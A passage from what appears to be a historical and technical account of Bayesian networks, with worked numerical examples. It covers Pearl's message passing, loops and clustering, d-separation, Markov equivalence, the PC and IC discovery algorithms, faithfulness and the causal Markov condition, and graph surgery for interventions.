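- P(A) = 0.1
- P(B | A) = 0.9, P(B | not A) = 0.2
- P(C | B) = 0.8, P(C | not B) = 0.1

Before anyone takes a reading, probabilities pass down the chain. The probability of a fever is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, so the probability of no fever is 0.73.

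Then the thermometer shows a high reading. The calculation now runs upwards, in four steps:

1. C sends B two weights, the probability of the reading with a fever (0.8) and without one (0.1).
2. B multiplies these by its own probabilities, which gives 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.216 and 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.073. Dividing by their sum, 0.289, gives P(B | C) = 0.747.
3. B works out how probable the reading is with and without an infection. With one, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Without one, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. B sends these two weights to A.
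4. A multiplies them by its own probabilities, which gives 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073 and 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216. Dividing by the sum gives P(A | C) = 0.253.

The high reading has raised the probability of an infection from 0.1 to about 0.25. The weights 0.73 and 0.24 need not add up to 1, because they are probabilities of the same reading under two different hypotheses. Each step uses only one node's table and the latest messages from its neighbours, not the joint distribution of all three variables, so a longer chain requires more steps but not larger ones.

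The infection is now more probable, which would normally make a fever more probable too. But if B were updated using the new 0.253 as fresh evidence from A, the probability of a fever would rise to 0.83, which would raise A again, and so on, counting a single reading repeatedly. Pearl avoided this by keeping the support a node gets from its causes separate from the support it gets from its effects. Before A sends a message back to B, it divides out B's contribution. Here the probabilities of infection and no infection become 0.253 / 0.73 and 0.747 / 0.24, which are in the ratio 1 to 9, the same as the original 0.1 and 0.9. The message therefore adds no new evidence, and the calculation stops with the probability of a fever at its correct value of 0.747.

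It is easy to count the same evidence twice when calculating by hand. Pearl does so in an example in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986), shortly before warning readers against it. Three murder suspects start with probabilities of guilt of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Fingerprints on the weapon contribute weights of 0.75, 0.61 and 0.54, which raise the first suspect's probability to 0.84. This suspect then produces an alibi, with weights of 0.1, 1 and 1. Multiplying the original probabilities by both sets of weights and rescaling gives 0.343, 0.349 and 0.309, which puts the second suspect narrowly ahead. The article instead prints 0.404, 0.333 and 0.263, with the first suspect still ahead, because its calculation starts from probabilities that already include the fingerprints and multiplies them by the fingerprint weights again.

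The 1982 method worked for trees, in which each variable has at most one parent. Kim and Pearl extended it to variables with several parents, so it could handle both the burglar and the earthquake. It still allowed at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the directions of the arrows.

### Loops and clusters

The sprinkler network breaks this condition because two paths connect Season to Wet, one through Sprinkler and the other through Rain. Suppose we observe that the pavement is wet. According to the sixteen entries of the joint distribution, the probability of a dry season is now 0.3806 / 0.684 = 0.556. In message passing, Wet sends weights to Sprinkler and Rain, and both pass weights on to Season. The algorithm multiplies the two sets together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, although both come from the same wet pavement, and gets 0.563 instead. Season then sends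 Rain a message that includes the weights from Sprinkler, Rain passes this on to Wet, and the same observation travels around the loop again. After the second round the probability is 0.572, and it settles near 0.573.

The error is small here, but the method does not limit its size. In *Bayesian Networks*, the paper that introduced the name, Pearl (1985) warned that messages could circulate indefinitely and would probably not reach a coherent result. He suggested several remedies, including merging the variables that cause the problem, which works for small loops. Another was to sample values at random many times, which eventually gives a coherent result but usually takes a very long time.

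A third remedy was to assume a value for one variable in the loop, which breaks the loop. If the season is dry, the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.125, and if the season is rainy, it is 0.829. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two seasons given the wet pavement (0.556 and 0.444) gives the correct answer, 0.437. The 1985 paper weighted them by the original probabilities of the seasons, which would give 0.477. Pearl's 1986 article has the right weights. But a network with many loops may require assuming values for many variables, and the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no variable.

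In 1988, the statisticians Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a more systematic method in "Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures and Their Application to Expert Systems". It passes messages between overlapping clusters of variables. To find the clusters, we first join any two parents of the same child by a line and drop all the arrowheads. In the sprinkler network, this adds a line between Sprinkler and Rain. Next, we add lines until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. The sprinkler network needs no more lines, because the one between Sprinkler and Rain is already such a shortcut. The clusters are the largest groups in which every variable has a line to every other. Here they are {Season, Sprinkler, Rain} and {Sprinkler, Rain, Wet}, which form a chain without a loop.

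The clusters share Sprinkler and Rain, so the messages concern the combinations of those two variables. When we observe a wet pavement, the second cluster sends the first the four probabilities of that observation:

| Sprinkler and rain | Weight | Dry season, before | Rainy season, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, rain | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| on, no rain | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| off, rain | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
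| off, no rain | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the columns gives 0.3806 for the dry season and 0.3034 for the rainy one. The probability of a dry season is therefore 0.556, which is the correct value. The evidence now reaches Season only once, because a single message covers both Sprinkler and Rain.

But each cluster needs a joint table, which grows exponentially with the number of variables in the cluster. In a densely connected network, the largest cluster may contain most of the variables, and then clustering saves little computation. In a later survey, Pearl points out that one can estimate the amount of computation before starting, and use an approximation if it is too large. No method can be expected to do well on every network, because exact updating is NP-hard in general, and no efficient algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem.

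### What the arrows meant

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method removes the arrowheads before calculating anything, so the arrows need not represent causes. The AI papers were less consistent about what the arrows meant. In Kim and Pearl's 1983 paper, every link represented "X causes Y". In 1985 Pearl wrote of "direct causal influences". In 1986 the links signified "direct dependencies", and Pearl wrote that the name "causal network" might be appropriate when people perceived the interactions as causal. Otherwise, the direction of the arrows was mainly a matter of "computational convenience".

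Builders still had good reasons to draw the arrows from causes to effects. Kim and Pearl insisted on this direction because they thought experts could judge the probability of a symptom given a disease more easily and more accurately than the probability of a disease given a symptom. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease. Kim and Pearl cited work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the example Pearl remembered in 2016, most people think that a blue-eyed mother is more likely to have a blue-eyed daughter than a blue-eyed daughter is to have a blue-eyed mother. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are the same. Pearl took the answer as evidence that people think causally. It supports the claim about ease, but it also suggests that people can find the causal direction easier without judging it more accurately.

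Pearl gave a better argument in a footnote to the 1986 article. How often a laboratory gets a certain reading from a certain type of fingerprint depends only on the laboratory's procedure. The probability that a suspect has that type, given the reading, also depends on how common the type is. Similarly, suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of infected people and 5% of others. A positive result means a 15% chance of infection in a town where 1% of people are infected, and a 67% chance where 10% are. An expert can use the same table for the test given the infection in both towns, but the table for the infection given the test has to change. Herbert Simon had already distinguished equations that could change separately from equations that could not. Pearl used the point to explain why some probabilities are easier to judge, but didn't yet use it to predict the effects of an action.

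The causal order also tends to produce fewer arrows. Pearl's example is a set of coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. With ten coins, the causal graph has ten arrows, one from each coin to the detector. If we start with the detector instead, the graph has 55 arrows, because each coin depends on the detector and on all the earlier coins. (If the detector has gone off and the first nine coins are tails, the tenth must be heads.) People tend to agree about which variables are directly connected, and Pearl's explanation was that they all start from the causal order.

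In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a 1988 conference paper despite the later date in its citation, Dan Geiger and Pearl (2013) list Wright's path analysis, influence diagrams, recursive models and Bayesian networks as members of one family. They describe a DAG as an economical way to represent conditional independences. They call the statements that fix each variable's parents a "causal input list", but explain that the word "causal" comes from an analogy with chronological order, in which causes come before their effects. They say that their proofs do not need this order.

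In 1986 Pearl tried to explain causes in terms of independence. If we ask several people in the street for the time, their answers agree closely, and we attribute this to a common standard time, not to people influencing one another. Given the standard time, the answers are independent. Pearl called such causes "merely names given to auxiliary variables" that make calculation easier, and suggested that people look for causes because tree-shaped models are quick to use. He also showed how to reconstruct a tree of hidden variables from the probabilities of the visible ones at its ends, if such a tree exists. But any node can serve as the root, with all the arrows pointing away from it, so the method can find the hidden "causes" without finding the direction of the arrows between them.

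In this account, causal thinking is a means of calculating probabilities, and the message passing in Pearl's networks calculated only what to believe after an observation. In his 2014 survey, Pearl instead described the networks' most distinctive feature as their ability to respond to changes in the world, such as someone disabling the sprinkler, and he attributed this ability largely to their causal organisation.

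## Reading independence and direction from a graph, 1985–1993

Each missing arrow in a Bayesian network stands for a conditional independence, and together the missing arrows imply others. Sewall Wright's tracing rule can identify some of them, since two variables in a path diagram are uncorrelated if no permitted route connects them. But the rule applies only when none of the other variables has been observed. In the second half of the 1980s, Pearl and two graduate students at UCLA, Thomas Verma and Dan Geiger, developed a test that also works when some variables have been observed. They called it d-separation, with the d standing for "directional". It soon helped researchers work out which arrows they could recover from data.

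### Chains, forks and colliders

In this test, a path is any route along the links of the graph, whichever way the arrows point. Each variable in the middle of a path is part of one of three patterns:

- Chain, A → B → C. An infection causes a fever, which causes a high thermometer reading. Once we know whether the patient has a fever, the reading tells us nothing more about the infection.
- Fork, A ← B → C. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, so they are dependent until we know the season.
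- Collider, A → B ← C. The sprinkler and the rain both wet the pavement. This gives no connection between them until we observe the pavement, and then it usually does.

The collider is the surprising case, as an example with two coins shows. Let X and Y be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Z be 1 if at least one of them is 1. Learning that Z = 1 rules out (0, 0). X is 1 in two of the three remaining combinations, so P(X = 1 | Z = 1) = 2/3. If we then learn that Y = 1, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) remain, so P(X = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 1) = 1/2. If we instead learn that Y = 0, X must be 1. The coins don't affect each other, but once we know that Z = 1, learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other.

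*Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a classroom example. Procrastination and test anxiety both lower exam grades. Even if the two are unrelated among students in general, they may be associated among students with low grades.

Indirect evidence about a collider has the same effect. Suppose we do not see Z, but a machine reports its value correctly 90% of the time. If it reports a 1, the probability that X = 1 is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. If we also learn that Y = 1, then Z must be 1 whatever the machine reports, and the probability that X = 1 returns to 0.5.

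The definition of d-separation combines these cases. A set S of observed variables blocks a path if either of the following holds:

1. The path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S.
2. The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Let us add the variable Slippery to the sprinkler network, with Wet as its only parent. There are two paths between Sprinkler and Rain, a fork through Season and a collider at Wet:

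| Observed variables | Path through Season | Path through Wet | Sprinkler and Rain d-separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | open | blocked | no |
| Season | blocked | blocked | yes |
| Season, Wet | blocked | open | no |
| Season, Slippery | blocked | open | no |

The joint distribution is consistent with this. Within the dry season, as we saw, the sprinkler gives no information about rain. If the pavement is also wet, the probability of rain is 0.125. It falls to 0.109 if the sprinkler is on and rises to 0.47 if it is off, because something else must then have wetted the pavement. Conditioning on more variables can therefore create a dependence as well as remove one.

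### Soundness and completeness

A test of this kind could report independences that do not hold or miss some that do. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, ruled out the first error. (Their proof dates from 1986. For this and several other papers from the period, 2013 is the year of an online reissue.) They started from the network's defining assumptions, that each variable is independent of the other earlier ones given its parents. They then added the variables one at a time, parents before children, and used Dawid's four properties of conditional independence to show that the test remains correct at each step.

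For example, suppose it is correct for the four-variable sprinkler network and we add Slippery. In the new graph, Sprinkler and Rain d-separate Season from Slippery. To prove that this independence really holds, we begin with two facts:

- Season ⊥⊥ Wet | {Sprinkler, Rain}, from the smaller network.
- Slippery ⊥⊥ {Season, Sprinkler, Rain} | Wet, the assumption that comes with the new variable.

Weak union and symmetry turn the second fact into Season ⊥⊥ Slippery | {Wet, Sprinkler, Rain}. Contraction combines this with the first fact to give Season ⊥⊥ {Wet, Slippery} | {Sprinkler, Rain}. Decomposition then drops Wet, leaving Season ⊥⊥ Slippery | {Sprinkler, Rain}.

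The general proof takes the same steps, but observing the newest variable might open a path, because that variable has no children yet and so is a collider on any path through it. If the graph still separates the two sides of the statement, at least one side has no open path to any of the new variable's parents, and the argument works from that side. Since the proof uses only the four properties, it also applies to other relations that have them, such as certain dependencies between the columns of a database.

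Geiger and Pearl proved that d-separation finds every independence that follows from the graph. For any independence statement that d-separation does not certify, they constructed a distribution that satisfies all the assumptions of the network but violates the statement. If the two variables are the ends of an unblocked chain, for instance, each variable in the chain can copy the one before it. No other test that uses only the arrows could therefore find more independences without making mistakes. Geiger and Pearl also found a way to merge several distributions into one that has an independence only if all of them have it. Merging one distribution for each uncertified statement gives a distribution with exactly the independences that d-separation certifies. Other distributions that fit the same graph may have extra independences by numerical coincidence, which no graphical test could detect.

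### Testing a large graph

Two variables in a large graph can have an enormous number of paths between them. In 1989 Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, gave an algorithm that avoids listing them. It first marks the observed variables and all their ancestors, then spreads outwards from the starting variable along the links. It can pass through a chain or a fork only if the middle variable is unobserved, and through a collider only if the collider is marked. The observed variables d-separate the starting variable from every other variable the algorithm does not reach. The algorithm records which links it has used, not just which variables it has visited, because where it can go next depends on the direction in which it arrived. Its running time is proportional to the number of links.

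Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues had proposed a different test for d-separation, based on the same construction as the clustering method for calculating probabilities. To test whether a set of observed variables d-separates two others, we keep only these variables and their ancestors, join any two parents of a common child, and drop the arrowheads. The observed variables d-separate the two if every path between them in the resulting graph, called the moralised ancestral graph, passes through an observed variable.

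To check whether Sprinkler and Rain are independent given Season, we remove Wet, because it is neither one of these three variables nor an ancestor of any of them. The only remaining path between Sprinkler and Rain goes through Season, so the graph implies that they are independent given Season. If we also observe Wet, we have to keep it and join its parents, Sprinkler and Rain, with a line. They are now directly connected, so the graph no longer implies independence. This is probably the easier test to do by hand. Joining the parents can add many lines, though, and Geiger and colleagues considered their own algorithm a moderate improvement, mainly for graphs with few links.

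They also used d-separation to find out which tables a calculation needs. They gave each variable an imaginary extra parent that represented the numbers in its table, and checked whether this parent had an open path to the variable of interest. To calculate the probability of rain in the sprinkler network, a program needs only the tables for Season and Rain.

### Separation without probabilities

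Zhang and colleagues found the conditions on paths hard to understand intuitively and looked for an explanation in terms of mechanisms. Their model has no probabilities. Each variable is a function of its parents and its own unobserved term, as in a structural equation. To test whether A and B are separated given S, we start with some set of values and change A by altering its unobserved term or that of an ancestor that can reach it without passing through S. If this changes a variable in S, we must restore that variable by altering its own unobserved term or those of ancestors that can reach it without passing through other variables in S. This may change other variables in S, which must then be restored in the same way. Each repair must start at a variable in S that the previous change could reach without passing through other variables in S. A and B are "semantically separated" if no such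 sequence, with any choice of functions, ends with a different value for B.

For a collider, let W be 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, and suppose A is 0 and B is 1. If we change A to 1, W becomes 0. We can restore W to 1 by changing B to 0, so A and B are not separated given W.

Zhang and colleagues proved that semantic separation agrees with d-separation in every DAG, and verified the proof with Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof. They admit that their full definition is not obviously more elementary than the path-based one, but it makes the rule for colliders easier to understand. If one cause of an effect changes and the effect stays the same, something else must have changed to compensate.

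Sargsyan (2026) used a similar program, Cubical Agda, to check the soundness of d-separation. The result for all finite DAGs concerns an "interventional" version, in which conditioning means setting variables to given values. For the ordinary version, in which conditioning means observing those values and updating the other probabilities by Bayes's rule, the proofs cover only the chain, the fork and the collider. Sargsyan did not formalise completeness.

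### Markov equivalent graphs

Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, as Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire do. Equivalent DAGs can represent exactly the same joint distributions. The number of possible DAGs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out. There are 25 for three variables and 29,281 for five, so comparing them one by one soon becomes impractical.

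In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) showed that Markov equivalence can be checked by looking at the graphs. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies (pairs of variables joined by an arrow in either direction) and the same v-structures (colliders whose parents are not adjacent). *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits the theorem to the statistician Morten Frydenberg, who published it in 1990.

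Equivalent graphs must agree on both features because their shared independences determine them. If an arrow joins two variables, no set of other variables can d-separate them; otherwise, the set of all their parents does. The independences therefore determine the adjacencies. In a path A – C – B whose ends are not adjacent, every set that separates A from B must contain C if C is the middle of a chain or a fork, and no such set can contain C if it is a collider. The independences therefore also determine which of these middle variables are colliders. When a collider's two parents are adjacent, no set separates them, so this comparison is impossible.

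The other half of the theorem is that agreement on these two features is enough. *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation* (2013) proves this by induction on the number of colliders, showing that every open path in one graph has a corresponding open path in the other.

In the four-variable sprinkler network, there are 14 ways to direct the four links without creating a loop. Only three of these leave Wet as a collider and Season as a non-collider:

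- Sprinkler ← Season → Rain
- Sprinkler → Season → Rain
- Sprinkler ← Season ← Rain

This is why we could reverse Season → Sprinkler without changing the joint distribution, but could not do the same with Sprinkler → Wet. The criterion also explains the trouble with exercise, sleep and mood. Each variable is adjacent to the other two, so there are no v-structures and all six orderings are equivalent.

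Some arrows outside the v-structures also have a fixed direction. If we add Slippery and link it to Wet, the arrow must point from Wet to Slippery in every equivalent graph. The reverse arrow would create a new v-structure, because Wet would become a collider between Sprinkler and Slippery, which are not adjacent. The ban on loops can also fix a direction. If two variables are linked, and arrows with fixed directions lead from the first to the second by another route, the link must also point from the first to the second, because the reverse would complete a loop.

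### Recovering arrows from data

Pearl's 1986 method for reconstructing hidden trees could not direct their branches because such trees contain no colliders. In 1987, Rebane and Pearl (2013), in *The Recovery of Causal Poly-Trees from Statistical Data*, allowed variables to have several parents but still required that at most one path join any two variables. They called such graphs polytrees.

To find the links, they used an algorithm that C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu had published in 1968. It calculates the mutual information between each pair of variables, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero only if they are independent. It then adds links in order from the strongest pair to the weakest, skipping any link that would close a loop. This works because two variables that are not neighbours always have less mutual information than any two neighbours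 on the path joining them, as long as there are no coincidental independences.

Rebane and Pearl looked for colliders to find the directions of the links. In the story of Mr Holmes's alarm, the arrows are Burglar → Alarm, Earthquake → Alarm, Alarm → Phone call and Earthquake → Radio report. Their method first finds these four links without directions. Burglars and earthquakes are independent, so both arrows must point into Alarm. Burglars and the phone call are dependent, so the alarm is not a collider between them, and the arrow must point from the alarm to the call. The link between the earthquake and the radio report remains undirected. Probabilities over these variables cannot rule out that radio reports cause earthquakes, and Rebane and Pearl say that someone has to supply such directions from outside.

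*Estimating large causal polytrees from small samples* (2022) describes this as one of the earliest attempts to reconstruct causal structure from data. It adds that estimating mutual information is slow and requires special assumptions about the distribution. It offers another method for cases with many more variables than observations.

Verma and Pearl extended the approach to DAGs in general. Their 1990 paper describes a procedure with three steps:

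1. For each pair of variables, search for a set that makes them independent. If there is none, join them with a link.
2. For each non-adjacent pair with a common neighbour, check whether they remain independent when that neighbour is added to the set. If not, point both arrows at the neighbour.
3. Direct any other link for which the opposite direction would create a new v-structure or a loop.

A version of this became known as the IC algorithm, for "inferred causation". It also allows for hidden common causes, which it represents with double-headed arrows. Verma and Pearl call one variable a genuine cause of another if an arrow from the first to the second appears in every model consistent with the data, including models with hidden variables. In the sprinkler example, wetness is a genuine cause of slipperiness, but the sprinkler is only a potential cause of wetness, because an equivalent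 model can replace the arrow between them with a hidden common cause.

The first step is difficult because, in the worst case, the number of possible separating sets doubles with each additional variable. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, reduced the search with an algorithm that became known as PC, after their first names. It starts with a link between every pair of variables. It first removes the links between variables that are independent, then the links between variables that are independent given one other variable, then given two, and so on. At each stage it conditions only on variables that are still neighbours of one of the pair, so removing links reduces the number of later tests.

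Applied to the sixteen probabilities of the sprinkler network, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. With nothing observed, all six pairs are dependent, so all six links stay.
2. With one variable observed, Sprinkler and Rain are independent given Season. The algorithm removes their link and records {Season} as the separating set.
3. With two variables observed, Season and Wet are independent given {Sprinkler, Rain}. The algorithm removes their link too.
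4. Sprinkler and Rain have two common neighbours. Season is in their separating set, so it is not a collider. Wet is not in the set, so both arrows point to Wet.

The links from Season to Sprinkler and Rain stay undirected. That is the correct answer, since the three equivalent graphs disagree about them.

In 1991 Spirtes and Glymour tested the algorithm on 20,000 simulated cases from a linear version of ALARM, a network for monitoring hospital patients with 37 variables and 46 links. It got 14% of the directions and fewer than 8% of the links wrong, and ran in under ten seconds. The network satisfied the algorithm's assumptions, so the test measured statistical errors but not how well those assumptions describe real patients.

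Later algorithms relax some of the restrictions. Colombo and Maathuis (2014) list several that allow hidden variables and one that allows feedback loops, all of which start with PC's method of removing links. Other algorithms can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. According to a lecture from the University of Edinburgh, these rely on asymmetries in the data and need additional assumptions. One method assumes linear equations with disturbances that are not normally distributed.

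### The causal Markov condition

IC and PC take for granted that the independences in the data match the d-separations in the true causal graph. In their 1993 book, which also contains a theorem about predicting the effects of manipulating a variable, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, divided this assumption into two main conditions:

- Causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of all the other variables that are not its effects.
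- Faithfulness: there are no conditional independences except those that follow from the causal Markov condition.

The causal Markov condition applies to sets of variables that leave out no common cause of their members. It resembles the defining property of a Bayesian network, which requires only that the independences implied by the graph hold. In a causal graph the arrows stand for causes, so the condition is a claim about how causes produce probabilities, and it could be false. A DAG with an arrow between every pair of variables satisfies the Markov condition for any distribution, so inferring from data that an arrow is missing requires a further assumption, such as faithfulness.

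Spirtes and colleagues prove that the causal Markov condition holds if each variable is a function of its direct causes and an outside influence, and the outside influences are independent of one another. They also say that people rely on the condition whenever they diagnose a fault in a car or an electrical circuit. But they describe the independence of the outside influences as partly a substantive assumption and partly a convention. They conclude that the graph is incomplete if the influences are dependent.

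This gives them a reply to many apparent counterexamples. In 1903 the statistician Udny Yule imagined a trait found in half of all fathers and sons but only 10% of mothers and daughters, with no inheritance in either line. If we pool equal numbers from both lines, 30% of all offspring have the trait, but 43% of offspring whose parent has it do. Spirtes and colleagues reply that the graph has left out sex, a common cause. In another example, a television has an unreliable switch. Even when we know that the switch is on, hearing sound makes it more likely that there is a picture. They reply that the missing variable is whether the circuit is closed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon used a game of pool, in which knowing that the cue ball has struck the other balls does not make their later positions independent. They reply that "a collision occurred" is too coarse a description, and that the positions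 would be independent given the cue ball's exact momentum.

These replies are persuasive because we have other reasons to believe in sexes, circuits and momentum. The reply to Elliott Sober is less satisfying. Sober pointed out that bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice have both risen over time, so they are correlated even though no common cause fully explains the correlation. Spirtes and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of populations from different times. That may be the right way to analyse such data, but if a date can serve as the missing common cause, it is hard to see what observation could count against the condition.

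The philosopher Nancy Cartwright tried to rule out this kind of reply. In her best-known example, a factory uses a process that produces the desired chemical only 80% of the time, purely by chance, and produces a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical. When the process runs, each product appears with probability 0.8. If the two were independent, they would appear together with probability 0.64, but they do so with probability 0.8. A defender of the condition can again suggest a missing variable that would explain both products, such as whether the reaction took place. Cartwright answers that if the process is truly random and produces both at once, no such intermediate state need exist.

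The disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary causes ever work in this way. Spirtes and colleagues accept that some quantum systems, such as pairs of particles created by a single event, appear to violate the condition. For larger systems, they assume it holds even if some of the causes are genuinely random. That assumption seems reasonable for pavements and televisions, where a closer look usually reveals an intermediate mechanism, but it does not refute Cartwright's example.

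### Cancelling paths and small samples

Faithfulness fails when effects along different paths cancel exactly. Suppose, as before, that exercise improves sleep with a coefficient of 0.6 and sleep improves mood with a coefficient of 0.5, but that exercise also makes people irritable, which gives it a direct effect on mood of −0.3. The correlation between exercise and mood is now −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. PC would remove the link between them at the first stage, without conditioning on any variable. Since sleep is not in the separating set, PC would then make it a collider, Exercise → Sleep ← Mood. This graph omits the arrow from exercise to mood and reverses the arrow from sleep to mood, and more data would not correct either error.

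Cancellation can also occur without opposing paths. If X and Y are fair coins and Z is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, then Z is independent of each coin separately. PC would remove every link, even though the two coins together determine Z.

The usual reply is that such coincidences are extremely unlikely. Verma and Pearl cite a result by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines that, under reasonable assumptions, the parameters that produce them have probability zero. If the direct effect were −0.29, or both coins were slightly biased, the dependence would reappear. Pearl calls the requirement stability because independences that follow from the graph, unlike coincidental ones, survive small changes in the parameters. Spirtes and colleagues add that social scientists rarely propose models that violate faithfulness, and treat a violation as an objection to a model.

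The argument from probability zero is weaker when someone has designed a system to keep a quantity constant. Cold weather cools a house but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating. If the thermostat works well, the indoor temperature is almost independent of the weather by design. Problems also arise when some variables determine others exactly. Rebane and Pearl note that if three variables are always equal, the data fit three different sets of links equally well.

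Near-cancellation is a more serious problem for anyone with a limited sample. Suppose the direct effect of exercise is −0.28, so that its correlation with mood is 0.02. Faithfulness holds, and with unlimited data PC would keep the link. But with 1,000 people, a standard test at the 5% level would miss a correlation this small about nine times in ten, and PC would then draw the same wrong graph as before. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 20,000 people. Verma and Pearl warned in 1990 that the number of observations a test needs grows exponentially with the number of variables it conditions on.

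More data do not always bring steady improvement, either. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Kevin Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson showed that even a method certain to find the right direction eventually can reverse any arrow it infers, any number of times, before settling on the right direction. In simulations, they produced two successive reversals. They also showed that methods based on statistical tests are as efficient as possible at avoiding such reversals, so the problem is not peculiar to PC.

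In *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007) proved a more encouraging result for large graphs with few links. They showed that PC finds the correct equivalence class with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, even if the number of variables also grows quickly. The theorem assumes that the variables are normally distributed and that every nonzero conditional correlation stays a certain distance away from zero, a distance that can shrink only slowly as the sample grows. The second assumption rules out near-cancellations, and a researcher with a single data set usually cannot check it.

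## Graph surgery: computing an intervention from a Bayesian network, 1986–1994

An expert, or an algorithm such as PC, may produce a network in which every arrow runs from cause to effect. To predict what happens when a passer-by turns on the sprinkler, we still need a rule for computing the effects of setting a variable. Influence diagrams had such a rule only for actions drawn in advance as decision nodes. In his 1994 paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013) objected that this was too much work. Someone diagnosing a faulty circuit would have to draw a node for every part a technician might replace and every point where someone might attach a battery. Engineers can work out the results of all these actions from the circuit diagram, and Pearl wanted to use causal networks in the same way.

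By then several people had found that we can compute the effect of an intervention by taking the product of tables that gives the joint distribution and leaving out the table of the variable that someone sets. The arithmetic is easy, but the rule depends on a new interpretation of the tables.

### One table, one mechanism

In an ordinary Bayesian network, the table for Sprinkler records how often the sprinkler runs in each season. In a causal one, it also describes a mechanism, such as a gardener who waters more in dry months. A passer-by who turns on the sprinkler overrides the gardener but does not affect the clouds or how water wets the pavement, so the other tables should stay the same. Pearl assumes in general that each elementary action overrides one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. People now often call this assumption modularity.

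Herbert Simon had asked for separately alterable mechanisms in 1953, when writing about systems of equations. Forty years later Simon returned to the subject with Marek Druzdzel, also of Carnegie Mellon. In 1993, Druzdzel and Simon (2013), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, showed how to turn any Bayesian network with discrete variables into a system of equations. Each variable becomes a function of its parents and a random number U, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the sprinkler network, the pavement is wet if

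- U ≤ 0.99, when the sprinkler is on and it rains
- U ≤ 0.9, when only the sprinkler is on
- U ≤ 0.8, when it only rains
- U ≤ 0.1, when neither happens.

This reproduces the table for Wet exactly. But the same construction works for a network whose arrows run in absurd directions, so having equations does not make a network causal. Druzdzel and Simon therefore added that a network reflects the causal structure of a system if and only if each variable and its parents take part in a separate mechanism, and each variable without parents gets its value from outside the system.

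They used a small model of road deaths to explain why the equations should be kept separate. The share of drunk drivers is set outside the model, drunk driving affects the number of accidents, and accidents affect the death rate among the people involved. If a government makes seat belts compulsory, only the equation for the death rate changes. Replacing the first equation with the sum of the first and third would leave the system's solutions unchanged, but the death rate would then appear in two equations, and it would no longer be clear which one to alter for the seat belts.

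Even in the original system, the analyst has to decide which mechanism the belts affect. Druzdzel and Simon concede that belts might also affect the number of accidents. If belted drivers took more risks, for example, the second equation would have to change too. They say that no formal test can show whether an equation describes a single mechanism. Sometimes one can check directly, as by pressing a car's clutch pedal to see what it disconnects. In the social sciences, the evidence is usually more indirect.

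### Leaving out a table

To derive the rule, we write each variable as a function of its parents and a disturbance,

Xi = fi(parents of Xi, Ui),

where the disturbances are independent of one another. These are structural equations like Sewall Wright's, but the functions can take any form. The joint distribution is the usual product of tables. Now suppose that someone sets the variable Xj to the value x′.

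1. We replace the equation for Xj with Xj = x′ and keep the other functions and their disturbances.
2. Xj now has no parents. Removing arrows cannot create a loop, so the graph is still a DAG, and the joint distribution is again a product of tables.
3. Every other variable has the same function and the same disturbance as before, so its table is the same too.
4. The new table for Xj gives x′ a probability of 1 and all other values a probability of 0.

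The result is the truncated factorisation:

P(x1, ..., xn | do(Xj = x′)) = product over all i except j of P(xi | parents of xi)

if xj = x′, and 0 otherwise. If someone sets several variables at once, we leave out all their tables.

The functions no longer appear in the answer. Many different functions can produce the same table, and Pearl stresses in the 2019 textbook section that it doesn't matter which is the true one. Anyone who has the right graph and ordinary records of all its variables can calculate the effect of an action nobody has yet taken.

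Leaving out a table is the same as dividing the joint probability by the corresponding entry, P(xj | parents of xj), if that entry is not zero. Ordinary conditioning instead divides it by P(xj), which is the same for all values of the other variables.

### The sprinkler, seen and set

To condition on seeing the sprinkler on, we divide each entry by P(on) = 0.5. To calculate the effect of turning it on, we divide the dry-season entries by P(on | dry) = 0.8 and the rainy-season entries by P(on | rainy) = 0.2. The entries with a wet pavement become:

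| Season | Rain | Original entry | Sprinkler seen on | Sprinkler set to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | yes | 0.0396 | 0.0792 | 0.0495 |
| dry | no | 0.3240 | 0.6480 | 0.4050 |
| rainy | yes | 0.0594 | 0.1188 | 0.2970 |
| rainy | no | 0.0360 | 0.0720 | 0.1800 |
| Total | | 0.4590 | 0.9180 | 0.9315 |

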